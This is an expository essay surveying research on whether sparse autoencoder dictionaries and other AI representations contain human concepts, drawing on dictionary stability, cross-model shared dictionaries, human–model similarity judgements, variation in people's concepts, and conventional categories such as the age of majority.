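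Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries by pairing their entries one to one so that the total similarity was as high as possible, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30%.

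A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never be that close, but two related concepts could be. In the animal example, "tame" and "large and tame" are exactly 45 degrees apart and would narrowly pass. So even some shared entries may differ in ways that matter to a labeller.

The share of entries without a counterpart fell slowly as more runs were added. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend fit a curve that levels off above zero better than one that falls to zero. Dictionaries were more alike when trained longer and less alike when larger. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of entries recurred, but it used smaller dictionaries and an older design that Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. They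 attribute the differences between dictionaries to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves). They conclude that a dictionary is one useful way of dividing the space and that its categories can be divided further.

Some of the entries that don't recur are still meaningful. One run had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given that description scored 0.865 at telling texts that activated the entry from texts that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. The entry paired with it in the other run was for short strings of characters inside longer words. If a labeller had been marking such citations, the intended concept would have been on the first run's list but possibly not on the second's.

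Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 to study which entries recur. On average, an entry reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. This is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the model was different, the dictionaries were smaller and the matching used only the decoder. Recurrence was also uneven, with many entries reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

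The unstable entries were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and they mostly responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions and in 11.3% of those for stable entries. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart 88% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable entries damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

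The unstable entries still occupied much the same region of the model's space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often find the same region but describe it with different axes, as with the two ways of describing the square of animals. They reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the space that the features spanned but not the features themselves.

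This is reassuring about common concepts but less so about rare ones, because an entry's average effect on prediction is a poor guide to how useful it is to a labeller. A dictionary could reconstruct a general collection of photographs very well without an entry for chest drains, but someone checking an X-ray classifier would need that entry.

Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary's entries will recur in another. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one design on the language model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of entries strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,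 the entries of two dictionaries converge as the data grow. One condition, which more data can't bring about, is that all the best possible dictionaries have the same entries, apart from their order.

Another of their tests was more encouraging. It measured how well the single best entry in each dictionary could detect particular concepts. Accuracy was broadly the same at every amount of data, and sometimes higher with less. So two dictionaries with few strictly matching entries can still each have one that works about equally well for a given purpose. The matching figures therefore probably overstate the problem for coverage. However, like the classification tasks that Peng and colleagues discuss, this test used concepts that people had already named.

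### What matching predictions guarantee

Separate models may differ more than two dictionaries of one model do. The natural latents theorems assume two agents with identical predictions, and there is a related result for the last layer of a neural network. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that represent an input $x$ as a list of numbers $f(x)$ and each possible output $y$, such as the next word, as another list $g(y)$. The model's probability for $y$ is

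$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)} .$$

Many language models and image classifiers have this form. Earlier researchers proved that if two such models have representations of the same length, use every dimension of them and give exactly the same probabilities, then $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some fixed invertible matrix $A$. If a weighted sum with weights $w$ picks out a concept in the first model, another weighted sum then picks it out in the second:

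$$w^\top f(x) = (A^\top w)^\top f'(x).$$

Quine's warning that equal predictions can come from radically different structures therefore applies to earlier layers but not to this one. Even in this layer, though, identical predictions don't determine the axes, because the matrix $A$ can rotate and stretch the space. A concept that is one dictionary entry in the first model could be spread over several entries in the second.

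In practice, separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails when predictions are only close. Two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions and still have representations that aren't related by any linear map. The proof uses models that are almost certain of their answers. If two classifiers both give "truck" a probability of 99.99%, the divergence stays tiny even if one gives most of the rest to "automobile" and the other gives it to "horse", so one can rearrange the clusters of pictures in their representations almost freely. In a series of simulated pairs, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average correlation between the best-matching directions of the two representations never rose above 0.001.

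The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not how often training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs of the same classifier had almost equal losses, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. This is weak evidence about large models because the classifiers represented each picture with only two numbers, which leaves little room to put every class next to the classes it resembles. The two classifiers' predictions also weren't especially close. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks ended up more alike.

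Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models' predictions, which includes improbable outputs. If this distance is small enough, the models' representations must be similar. But for a representation with 1,000 numbers, their bound guarantees nothing unless the distance is below 0.0005, and even the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to apply.

### One dictionary for several models

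Theory doesn't settle whether real models are linear translations of one another, so researchers have tried to translate them. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post by an independent researcher, compares nine copies of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model trained from different seeds. In most layers, one copy's dictionary reconstructed another copy's representations worse than always guessing their average would. After a single rotation lined up the two copies, the reconstruction captured between 85% and 99% of the variance. Such a high score is poor evidence that the copies have the same individual concepts on different axes, because random noise with the right averages and correlations scored between 94% and 98% on the same kind of test.

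In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given entry is supposed to stand for the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. The correlation between an entry's activity in one model and its activity in another was also 1.8 times as strong as for entries matched across separately trained dictionaries.

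Training forces much of this agreement. Half the time, all four models jointly determine which 128 entries will be active for a piece of text. Otherwise, one model chosen at random determines them for all four. The autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct each model's representation from every other model's entries. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages the same entries to activate to the same degree across models, so it isn't surprising that this dictionary beat ones that weren't trained for agreement. When the 128 entries were selected separately for each model, an average of only 59 were common to all four.

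Training can't create this agreement from nothing, though, because each encoder is little more than a weighted sum for every entry. The information must already be in each model in an easily readable form. The best evidence comes from models that Ognev and colleagues added after freezing the dictionary. Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had trained the dictionary, did as well with it as with a dictionary of its own. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different design, reached 97% of that standard. The new models' encoders were still trained to select the same entries as the original models, but the entries themselves had not been fitted to the new models.

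Ognev and colleagues also did not train for shared meaning. When a description of an entry was clear in one model, it was usually fairly clear in the others. But only 17.2% of the entries they evaluated had a shared description that met their standard of clarity in any model. Measures of the role an entry plays correlated at only about 0.5 between models, so two models may detect the same thing but use it differently.

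In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained adapters that map the representations of four language models into a common space, then trained a single sparse autoencoder there, with 32,768 entries and 32 active at a time. They measured overlap by dividing the number of entries active in both models by the number active in either. For the same text, the overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61 for every pair of the four models, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means the two models share 24 of their 32 active entries. Overlap with OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to train the autoencoder or the common space, fell in the same range.

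Here too, agreement was a goal of training. The adapters learned to map the same text to the same place whichever model had processed it, and OLMo's adapter learned to imitate the average of the other four. A single encoder then processed all the adapters' outputs, so the overlap mainly measures how well the adapters work. Kim and colleagues had also screened their models by testing whether a linear map into one Llama model's space could pick out the matching text from 4,096 candidates. Models scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and only the high-scoring group entered the main study. The low scores are a reason not to generalise to every capable model, although some of those models might have passed with a better choice of layer or a more flexible map.

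### In every model but missing from the list

These experiments support the claim that many concepts can be recovered from models of quite different origins. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers for nine distinctions, including whether a text is mathematical and whether a film review is positive, on the common representations of the four original models. The classifiers scored an average of 0.966 on those four models and 0.959 when applied unchanged to OLMo, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

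Recovering a concept this way requires labels that already pick it out, and in hypothesis enumeration the labels are ambiguous. Suppose a person has labelled 20 photographs and a model represents each with 1,000 numbers. Unless the photographs line up in some special way, a linear classifier can reproduce any of the 1,048,576 possible ways of labelling them, and infinitely many directions fit each one equally well. Even if the direction for "tame" is among them in every model, that doesn't help anyone find it. A list of 32,768 entries does narrow the search, if it includes "tame" or something close to it.

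One remedy for a missing entry is to pool the dictionaries from several runs. Nine dictionaries of 32,768 entries contain at most 294,912 in total, so finding the intended entry takes at most four more well-chosen yes-or-no questions than with one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled dictionaries for a different purpose, removing near-duplicates and keeping the entries most likely to recur. The resulting dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's representations about as well as an ordinary one. A list of what humans might mean should also keep the entries less likely to recur, because the intended concept may be one that only a few runs find. If the curve that Paulo and Belrose fitted is right, each new run will add more such entries, and no finite number of runs will complete the list.

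Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that high scores for automatic descriptions don't guarantee that a dictionary has recovered features the model learned and uses. Dictionaries can get plausible descriptions even when the network has random weights. A dictionary entry that doesn't match a learned feature could still be a useful candidate, since a labeller cares only about which cases it covers. But finding it in several models wouldn't be evidence that learning about the world leads to that concept.

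Ognev and colleagues also started from concepts people had named and looked for matching entries in the shared dictionary, which is the direction that matters most for coverage. They took 13 families of concepts from earlier research, wrote or collected eight matched pairs of texts for each, and looked for entries that responded to the difference in all four models. They then checked the texts that activated each entry most strongly. Most candidates failed this check, but a few passed, including one that responded to the same evaluation in two languages. Some of those that failed had responded to the difference in every model but turned out to track a related topic, so they were proxy concepts that all four models shared.

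## How closely people's concepts match the models' and one another's

Convergence among models covers human concepts only if people converge on the same concepts. Wherever people divide up the world differently, the models' lists would miss the intended concept, even if all capable models had exactly the same ones. Researchers can't run a sparse autoencoder on a person, so they mostly compare people with models through judgements that both can make.

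### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, participants see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. Given a tomato, a cucumber and a fire engine, they might pick the fire engine because it isn't food, or the cucumber because it isn't red. Participants aren't told how to compare the objects, so their choices reveal which properties matter most to them.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5, which read a description of each object, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw photographs. They used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion triplets. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that 12,340 people had judged for an earlier study.

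Du and colleagues then looked for a small set of dimensions, such as "related to food", that would account for each system's choices. Every object $i$ gets a list $x_i$ of weights, one per dimension and none below zero. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the predicted probability that someone groups $i$ with $j$, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

$$\frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}+e^{x_i \cdot x_k}+e^{x_j \cdot x_k}} .$$

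Suppose the tomato has weights of 2 for food and 1 for redness, the cucumber 2 and 0, and the fire engine 0 and 2. The fire engine is then the odd one out with probability 0.87. If we double every weight for redness, the cucumber is the odd one out with probability 0.98. So opposite choices can come from the same concepts, and so can different nearest neighbours.

Earlier research had found 66 dimensions in the human choices, so Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model. For ChatGPT, 31 of the 66 had a correlation above 0.4 with some human dimension, and for Gemini, 42 did. Chance alone would almost never produce such a correlation across 1,854 objects. But 0.4 is still a loose match, because one dimension then accounts for only 16% of the other's variation.

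People had dimensions for white, red and black, but neither model did. The models had finer distinctions between kinds of things. ChatGPT, for example, had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock. Some dimensions also merged. For example, people had one dimension for animals and another for disgusting things, while Gemini had one for insects.

However, a system can have a concept without having a dimension for it. The models had a dimension for vegetables and people didn't, but people know what a vegetable is. Du and colleagues suggest that people group vegetables under food when they compare objects. Similarly, Gemini may well be able to recognise red things without using redness to decide which objects belong together.

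A model's answers can also match people's judgments better than its internal representations do. Du and colleagues calculated similarities between 48 of the objects from the answers of a newer model, Qwen2-VL, and again from its representations of the pictures. The similarities from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, and those from its representations at 0.42. The representations came from the part of the model that processes images, so the difference may reflect what the rest of the model adds. For Llama 3.1, a language model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Reading concepts from a single layer may therefore miss some that the whole model can use.

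These models are old, and Du and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 2,171 triplets, but a later comparison also found a gap between models and people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used LLaMA3-70B's representations to predict people's choices. The predictions were less than about 68% accurate, which is the limit set by disagreement among people.

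Some of the gap probably comes from learning without senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on ratings of about 4,442 words. The models recovered the features of human concepts that don't depend on sensing and moving, but not the ones that do.

### An animal dimension that includes cages

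A dimension can look like a human concept but cover different cases. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the same human choices with those of VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed its choices for 20 million triplets by pairing the two pictures whose internal representations were most similar.

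The choices yielded 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, while the network had more that concerned how things look or that mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions as well as pictures. Overall, the similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 between people and the first network.

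One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals. Mahner and colleagues used several standard methods to check such labels. They mapped which parts of a picture affected a dimension and generated new pictures that scored as highly as possible on it. The results generally agreed with the labels people had given. But when the researchers looked for pictures that scored highly on the human animal dimension and low on the network's, or the reverse, they found that the network's dimension missed some animals and included cages and wire mesh.

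The network's animal dimension is thus a proxy concept with a convincing description. A cage is a good sign of an animal in many photographs, so the dimension would match people's concept of an animal until someone labelled a photograph of an empty cage. Checking candidate concepts by their names or highest-scoring pictures can miss this kind of mismatch. VGG-16 may still have the information needed to recognise animals, because the 70 dimensions summarise its similarity judgements and leave out much of what it represents.

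Earlier work suggests that models often have the right information but weight it differently than people do. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, adjusted networks' representations with a linear transformation, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Fitting it to one set of human judgements substantially improved the match with two other sets. A model's size and design made almost no difference to how well it matched people, but its training data and task mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

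That pattern counts somewhat against the idea that models' concepts become more like people's as the models become more capable, at least for vision models of that period. It fits the alternative that a model has the concepts needed for its data and task.

### Category boundaries and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with people on which items belong to a category and how typical of it each item is. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s in which people rated how good an example of its category each item was. For instance, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

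To test whether models draw category boundaries where people do, Shani and colleagues used a clustering program to divide each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people had categories. They scored the match from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for identical groupings. The average score at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older and simpler methods that represent words by the words found near them, did about as well as recent language models. The broad categories are apparently easy to recover from patterns in human writing, so finding them in many language models is weak evidence that a learner without that writing would form them.

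Shani and colleagues tested typicality by measuring how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and comparing this with people's ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, and BERT's was 0.38. The researchers conclude that the models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

The typicality result may partly reflect a crude way of measuring what the model represents. The distance between two words depends on everything the model represents about them, including how formal or common they are, so a model could represent typicality along a separate direction that barely affects this distance. Typicality also doesn't matter for many purposes, since a penguin is fully a bird. It matters when the intended concept comes in degrees, as when someone chooses pictures of birds for a children's alphabet book.

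Shani and colleagues also report that models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, meaning they better balance simplicity and closeness among a group's members. This was largely inevitable, because the clustering program searches for groups whose members are close together in the model's space, and the score rewards that closeness. People didn't choose their categories for compactness in any model's space. Even so, a list of hypotheses that contains only a model's tightest clusters will favour concepts that are tidier than people's.

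### What AlphaZero learned without people

All of the models above learned from material that people had written or photographed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts.

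The overlap between AlphaZero's chess concepts and people's is some of the best evidence for convergence, because AlphaZero could not have copied the concepts from people. But the evidence is narrow. AlphaZero and human players have the same board, rules and goal, and chess defines the pieces and squares in advance. A learner that has to divide a garden into things, and shares no goal with the gardener, has much less help in arriving at the gardener's concepts.

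AlphaZero plays chess better than any human, so it may also have concepts that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people. They did this in four steps.

1. They searched AlphaZero's representations for directions that could stand for concepts. To keep each one simple, they looked for the vector with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfied the conditions defining the concept. Some of these concepts motivate a plan over several moves.
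2. They kept concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
3. They kept those that another AI system could learn and then use to solve a task.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

In one such position, most players would take a pawn with a rook to continue attacking on the side of the board where the kings usually shelter. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its first row to start regrouping on the other side. After studying examples of AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters became better at finding the moves it would choose.

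Concepts that only the model has can't reduce coverage, because adding them to the list doesn't remove any others. Even 31 of them for every shared concept would add only five well-chosen questions. The labeller can answer these without understanding the model's concepts, because each question is about a case.

Concepts that the model has and people lack cause two indirect problems. More candidates will fit the first few labels by chance, so the program needs more labels to identify a match reliably. A sparse autoencoder also has a fixed number of dictionary entries, and those it uses for machine concepts are unavailable for human ones. Coverage fails only for concepts that people have and the model lacks, and Schut and colleagues expect that such concepts exist too.

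Encouragingly, the grandmasters could learn what AlphaZero had found, which suggests that the difference between brains and networks doesn't fix the gap between their concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, many of the new concepts combined familiar ones in ways that depart from the usual principles of play, so they may have been easy for an expert to learn. But the third step had removed concepts that were hard to teach, and four players is a small sample. Choosing the same moves as AlphaZero also doesn't prove that a player has the same concept. And the experiment concerns people learning from a machine, whereas coverage requires the machine to have already learned what people mean, either from the world or from people themselves.

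### How many concepts of a finch

So far "the human concept" has meant an average over many people. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked how many different concepts people attach to the same word. They assigned each of 1,799 people in the United States one animal or politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

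A statistical model then grouped people who gave similar answers. It used more groups only when they explained the answers better, and it accounted for people sometimes answering inconsistently. With about a hundred people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

Some variants will be too rare to turn up in such a sample. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If $n$ people fall into $S$ observed groups, of which $f_1$ have one member and $f_2$ have two, the basic estimate for the whole population is

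$$S + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Many groups with only one member suggest that further sampling would find more groups. If 100 people fall into 10 groups, four with one person each and two with two people each, the estimated total is about 14 groups. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants.

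The number of variants matters less than how people are spread across them. If a fraction $p_i$ of people have variant $i$, two people chosen at random have the same one with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2 .$$

For example, if 60% of people have one variant of a concept and the other 40% are evenly divided among four others, the probability that two randomly chosen people have the same variant is 40%. Marti and colleagues estimated this probability at 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians.

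People were mostly unaware of how many others shared their answers. For every question, they estimated how many out of 100 others would agree with them, and they typically said about two thirds, whether the true share was 20% or 70%. Even people whose answer almost nobody else gave usually thought they were in the majority. Estimates rose only when at least 80% agreed. A labeller is therefore unlikely to warn anyone that an intended concept is unusual.

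These groups are probably not all different concepts in the sense that matters for labelling. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. Someone with no settled view might also answer such an odd question arbitrarily, then remember that answer and repeat it when asked again, which would look like a stable difference. And if people differ by degrees, say in how much weight they give to an animal's size, a program that looks for groups may divide a continuous range into separate groups.

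Marti and colleagues' second experiment helps separate these possibilities. They asked 1,000 other people whether each animal or politician had each of 105 features, and again found multiple groups for each word. But people agreed almost unanimously on many features, such as that seals are slippery and have no feathers. They disagreed about whether seals are graceful, though Marti and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have the same idea of a seal and different ideas of gracefulness.

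### Seventy in Danish, impressed in Italian

If words label divisions that everyone finds in the world, a word and its translation should have closely matching meanings, especially for ordinary physical things. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) tested this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages.

They represented each word by the contexts where it appears in its language's Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", they took the 100 words closest to "beautiful" and correlated their similarities to "beautiful" with their French translations' similarities to "beau". They then did the same starting from "beau" and averaged the two correlations. "Colourful", for instance, has a similarity of 0.55 to "beautiful", but its French translation has a similarity of only 0.22 to "beau", which lowers the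 correlation.

Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives matched best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. Many words for natural things scored lower.

| Word | Average match across languages |
|---|---|
| food | 0.42 |
| wind | 0.38 |
| dog | 0.37 |
| sad | 0.32 |
| water | 0.28 |
| move | 0.14 |
| feather | 0.12 |
| branch | 0.12 |

English matched itself at only 0.53 on average when the two sets of representations came from different collections of text. The 0.37 for "dog" is therefore closer to a full match than it looks, and some low scores may be noise. But noise can't explain why words matched better between languages with more similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues allowed for geography and shared ancestry.

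One study found no link between how concrete a word is and how well it matched. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) later found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. It used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 people with the same range of native languages. Both studies found that meanings vary with culture and geography, but their results differ on which words vary most.

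The high score for numbers counts against treating agreement between languages as a sign of natural abstractions. Counting in tens is a cultural invention, as Thompson and colleagues point out, and so is a calendar of twelve months. Once people adopt such a system, it tightly constrains how its words relate to one another.

A low score is equally poor evidence that two words cover different things. The Danish word for 70, "halvfjerds", comes from an old expression for three and a half twenties. Danish number words of this kind match their translations slightly less well than other Danish number words do, yet "halvfjerds" and "seventy" refer to exactly the same number. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of the words for "rose" in two languages, which can cover the same flowers even though only one suggests romance.

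Other differences do affect which cases a word covers. Thompson and colleagues note that "impressed" is clearly positive in English, while its Italian translation, "impressionato", is more negative. If an Italian speaker labels reactions to a film as "impressionato", a model that has only the English concept may list a candidate meaning that leaves out viewers who were shaken.

### Whose concept the list must contain

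Whether an inventory covers what people mean therefore depends on the person or group. It may contain one gardener's concept of a weed but not a neighbour's, so the question of whether it contains "the" concept may have no single answer.

A concept learned from many people may not match any one person's concept. Suppose one gardener calls a plant a weed if it spreads by itself, a second if it grows outside the rows, and a third if it isn't edible. If half of all plants have each property, independently of the others, any two gardeners disagree about half the plants. A model that learns to give the majority's answer disagrees with each gardener about a quarter of the plants. The inventory still covers all three gardeners' concepts if it also lists the three properties separately.

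A defender of natural abstractions can reply that real variants overlap far more than this, because they share a core. People agree that seals are slippery and rarely argue about whether a robin is a bird. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov, who used drawings of cups and bowls of varying height and width and found that people disagreed more about unusual shapes than about typical ones. Other researchers found the same for other categories. On this view, the core of "cup" could be a natural abstraction even though people draw its boundary in slightly different places.

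This reply works well when most cases are typical. Almost anyone's concept of a cup is good enough for sorting photographs of kitchens. The reply works less well for the questions used in hypothesis enumeration, because the program looks for cases that its candidates classify differently, and these are often unusual cases that people disagree about too. If the program pools answers from several labellers, the combined answers may contradict every candidate on the list, including any that exactly match one labeller's concept.

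## Concepts fixed by convention, and what human text supplies

People who disagree about an unusual cup can at least examine it, but examining a person won't tell you whether they have reached the age of majority, when the law starts to treat them as an adult. In Japan that age was 20 until April 2022, when a new law lowered it to 18. Everyone aged 18 or 19 became a legal adult overnight, with no change in their bodies or minds.

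The age of majority is a conventional concept, meaning that people set its boundary by decision or custom. Another is a company's category of "amber" customers, which might mean those who have paid late twice and need a manager's approval for new orders. "Weed" depends partly on gardening custom and partly on what a particular gardener wants, and one person's "my good shirts" may depend only on that person's habits. A learner that studied only the physical properties of bodies, plants and cloth would have no reason to form any of these concepts.

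### Lilies, onions and whales

The philosopher John Dupré argued in 1981 that everyday categories of living things often don't match biological ones. Botanists at the time placed onions and garlic in the lily family, but cooks didn't group them with lilies. Dupré thought neither was mistaken, because organisms share many real similarities, and which ones should define a category depends on what the category is for. He called this view promiscuous realism. Botanists have since moved onions to another family, but that gave cooks no reason to classify them differently.

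Overlapping categories don't by themselves count against natural abstractions. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan asked Wentworth about the old view that a whale is a fish, and Wentworth replied that a whale is at least on the edge of both the fish and mammal categories. Comparing it with fish helps explain its body shape, while comparing it with other mammals helps explain its metabolism and genes, which are mostly what biologists study. "Onion" can be natural for a cook in the same way, because flavour supports many predictions that a family tree doesn't.

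Wentworth also suggested that if people keep getting confused when they use a word with one another, that is a sign that the word has no natural abstraction behind it. "Adult" in the legal sense causes less confusion than "fish" does, but this is because parliaments and courts keep its meaning clear. A lack of confusion is therefore poor evidence that a concept comes from the structure of the physical world.

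Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described a more troublesome kind of category in his August 2008 essay "Unnatural Categories". The essay's point, as summarized by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, is that some categories are hard to learn because people draw them according to what matters for their goals.

The category "poison" is only mildly difficult to learn. Hemlock and cyanide have nothing obvious in common that carrots lack, but you can find out which substances are poisonous from what they do to people. An unnatural category, in Yudkowsky's sense, has a boundary that depends sensitively on what someone values. Suppose a person who wants paperclips for their own sake shows a machine many examples, along with near misses such as staples, and the machine learns to sort them as the person does. The machine may still count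 paperclips the size of a molecule, which the person never thought to mention, and no test on those objects could reveal that the person would have rejected them.

"Weed" is somewhere between the two. As with a poison, you can tell whether a plant is a weed by how it affects a person, here by whether the gardener pulls it up. But for a new kind of plant, the answer depends on what the gardener would decide.

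### When use makes a category natural

In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader suggested that an unnatural category can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict things far away. Wentworth agreed and added that the same can happen without agents. As long as there are many related trees, one tree's genetic sequence is informative about the others. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, much of its sequence would predict nothing about anything else.

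The age of majority fits this account well. If you watch whom either of two banks in the same country allows to sign for a loan, you can soon work out the legal age. Once you know it, you can learn little more from the first bank's decisions about whom the second will turn away for being too young. The legal age is therefore close to a natural latent for this part of the banks' behaviour.

The number is also unusually easy to pass on unchanged. Wentworth told Filan about the telephone theorem, which applies to worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours. Roughly, the theorem is that information stays relevant over a long distance only if each step preserves it almost perfectly. Noise soon destroys most physical detail, but people can copy "18" thousands of times in statutes, forms and websites without changing it.

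Evidence of what "weed" means in general is more widespread than evidence of which plants a particular gardener counts as weeds. Books, garden centres and neighbours' complaints all provide evidence that people pull up plants growing where they don't want them. But if one gardener tolerates daisies and not clover, that has few effects beyond her garden. A model could easily learn the general concept from public sources without being able to identify which of her plants she considers weeds.

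A customer's amber status has strong effects, but only locally. Inside the company, it helps to predict who signs an order, how soon the goods leave and how polite the emails are. The category would therefore be useful to a model trained on those emails, but not to one trained on public web pages. Wentworth made a similar point when Filan asked him about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. He answered that each signal would be a natural abstraction only in the region it reaches.

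A category can also be widely used but predict very little. The discussion of *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021) includes the example of someone with a fake promotion to "Vice President of Sorting". The title predicts what is on the person's business card, but not their pay or duties. If the company stopped treating amber customers differently and kept only the label, "amber" would predict just as little.

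Of the four concepts, "my good shirts" helps predict the fewest things. A household robot could learn it, since it might predict what the shirts' owner wears to dinner and which shirts go in the dryer, but it helps predict almost nothing else.

A category can also become influential too late to shape a model's concepts. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined "dwarf planet", and Pluto became one. The term now appears in textbooks worldwide, but a model trained only on text from before that year would have had no basis for grouping exactly those objects together. The same is true of any category that people create after a model's training ends, however widely they go on to use it.

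How often a concept must appear for a model to learn it depends on how much of the model's capacity it takes up. Suppose storing a rule takes 200 bits and the rule saves two bits each time it helps predict a word. After 100 uses, it has saved as many bits as it takes to store. Training involves no explicit calculation like this, but limited capacity has a similar effect. The age of majority easily passes such a threshold in any large collection of text, while a rule in a single leaked company handbook probably doesn't.

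Wentworth's reply therefore lets conventions that leave many traces count as natural, but it makes naturalness depend on which part of the world a learner observes. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* raises a deeper objection. If we call a category natural because it helps to predict or control certain other things, we must already have chosen those things. We can't avoid the choice by saying that a natural category is useful for many purposes, because every category is useful for equally many if all purposes count.

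For example, there are 35 ways to divide eight equally likely cases into two groups of four. Knowing a case's group under one division helps you guess its group under 16 of the other 34, but not under the remaining 18. This is true whichever division you start with, so by this count "weed" is no less useful for prediction than "flowering plant".

The objection is right about arbitrary divisions, but nobody trains a model to predict all of them. A language model has to predict what people write, so the distinctions useful to it are those that help it predict human text.

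### Learning concepts because people used them

This suggests that a model may instead have human concepts because people used them in the text it learned from, whether or not a learner without that text would form them. If so, the list could include the intended concept even if that concept isn't a natural abstraction of the physical world.

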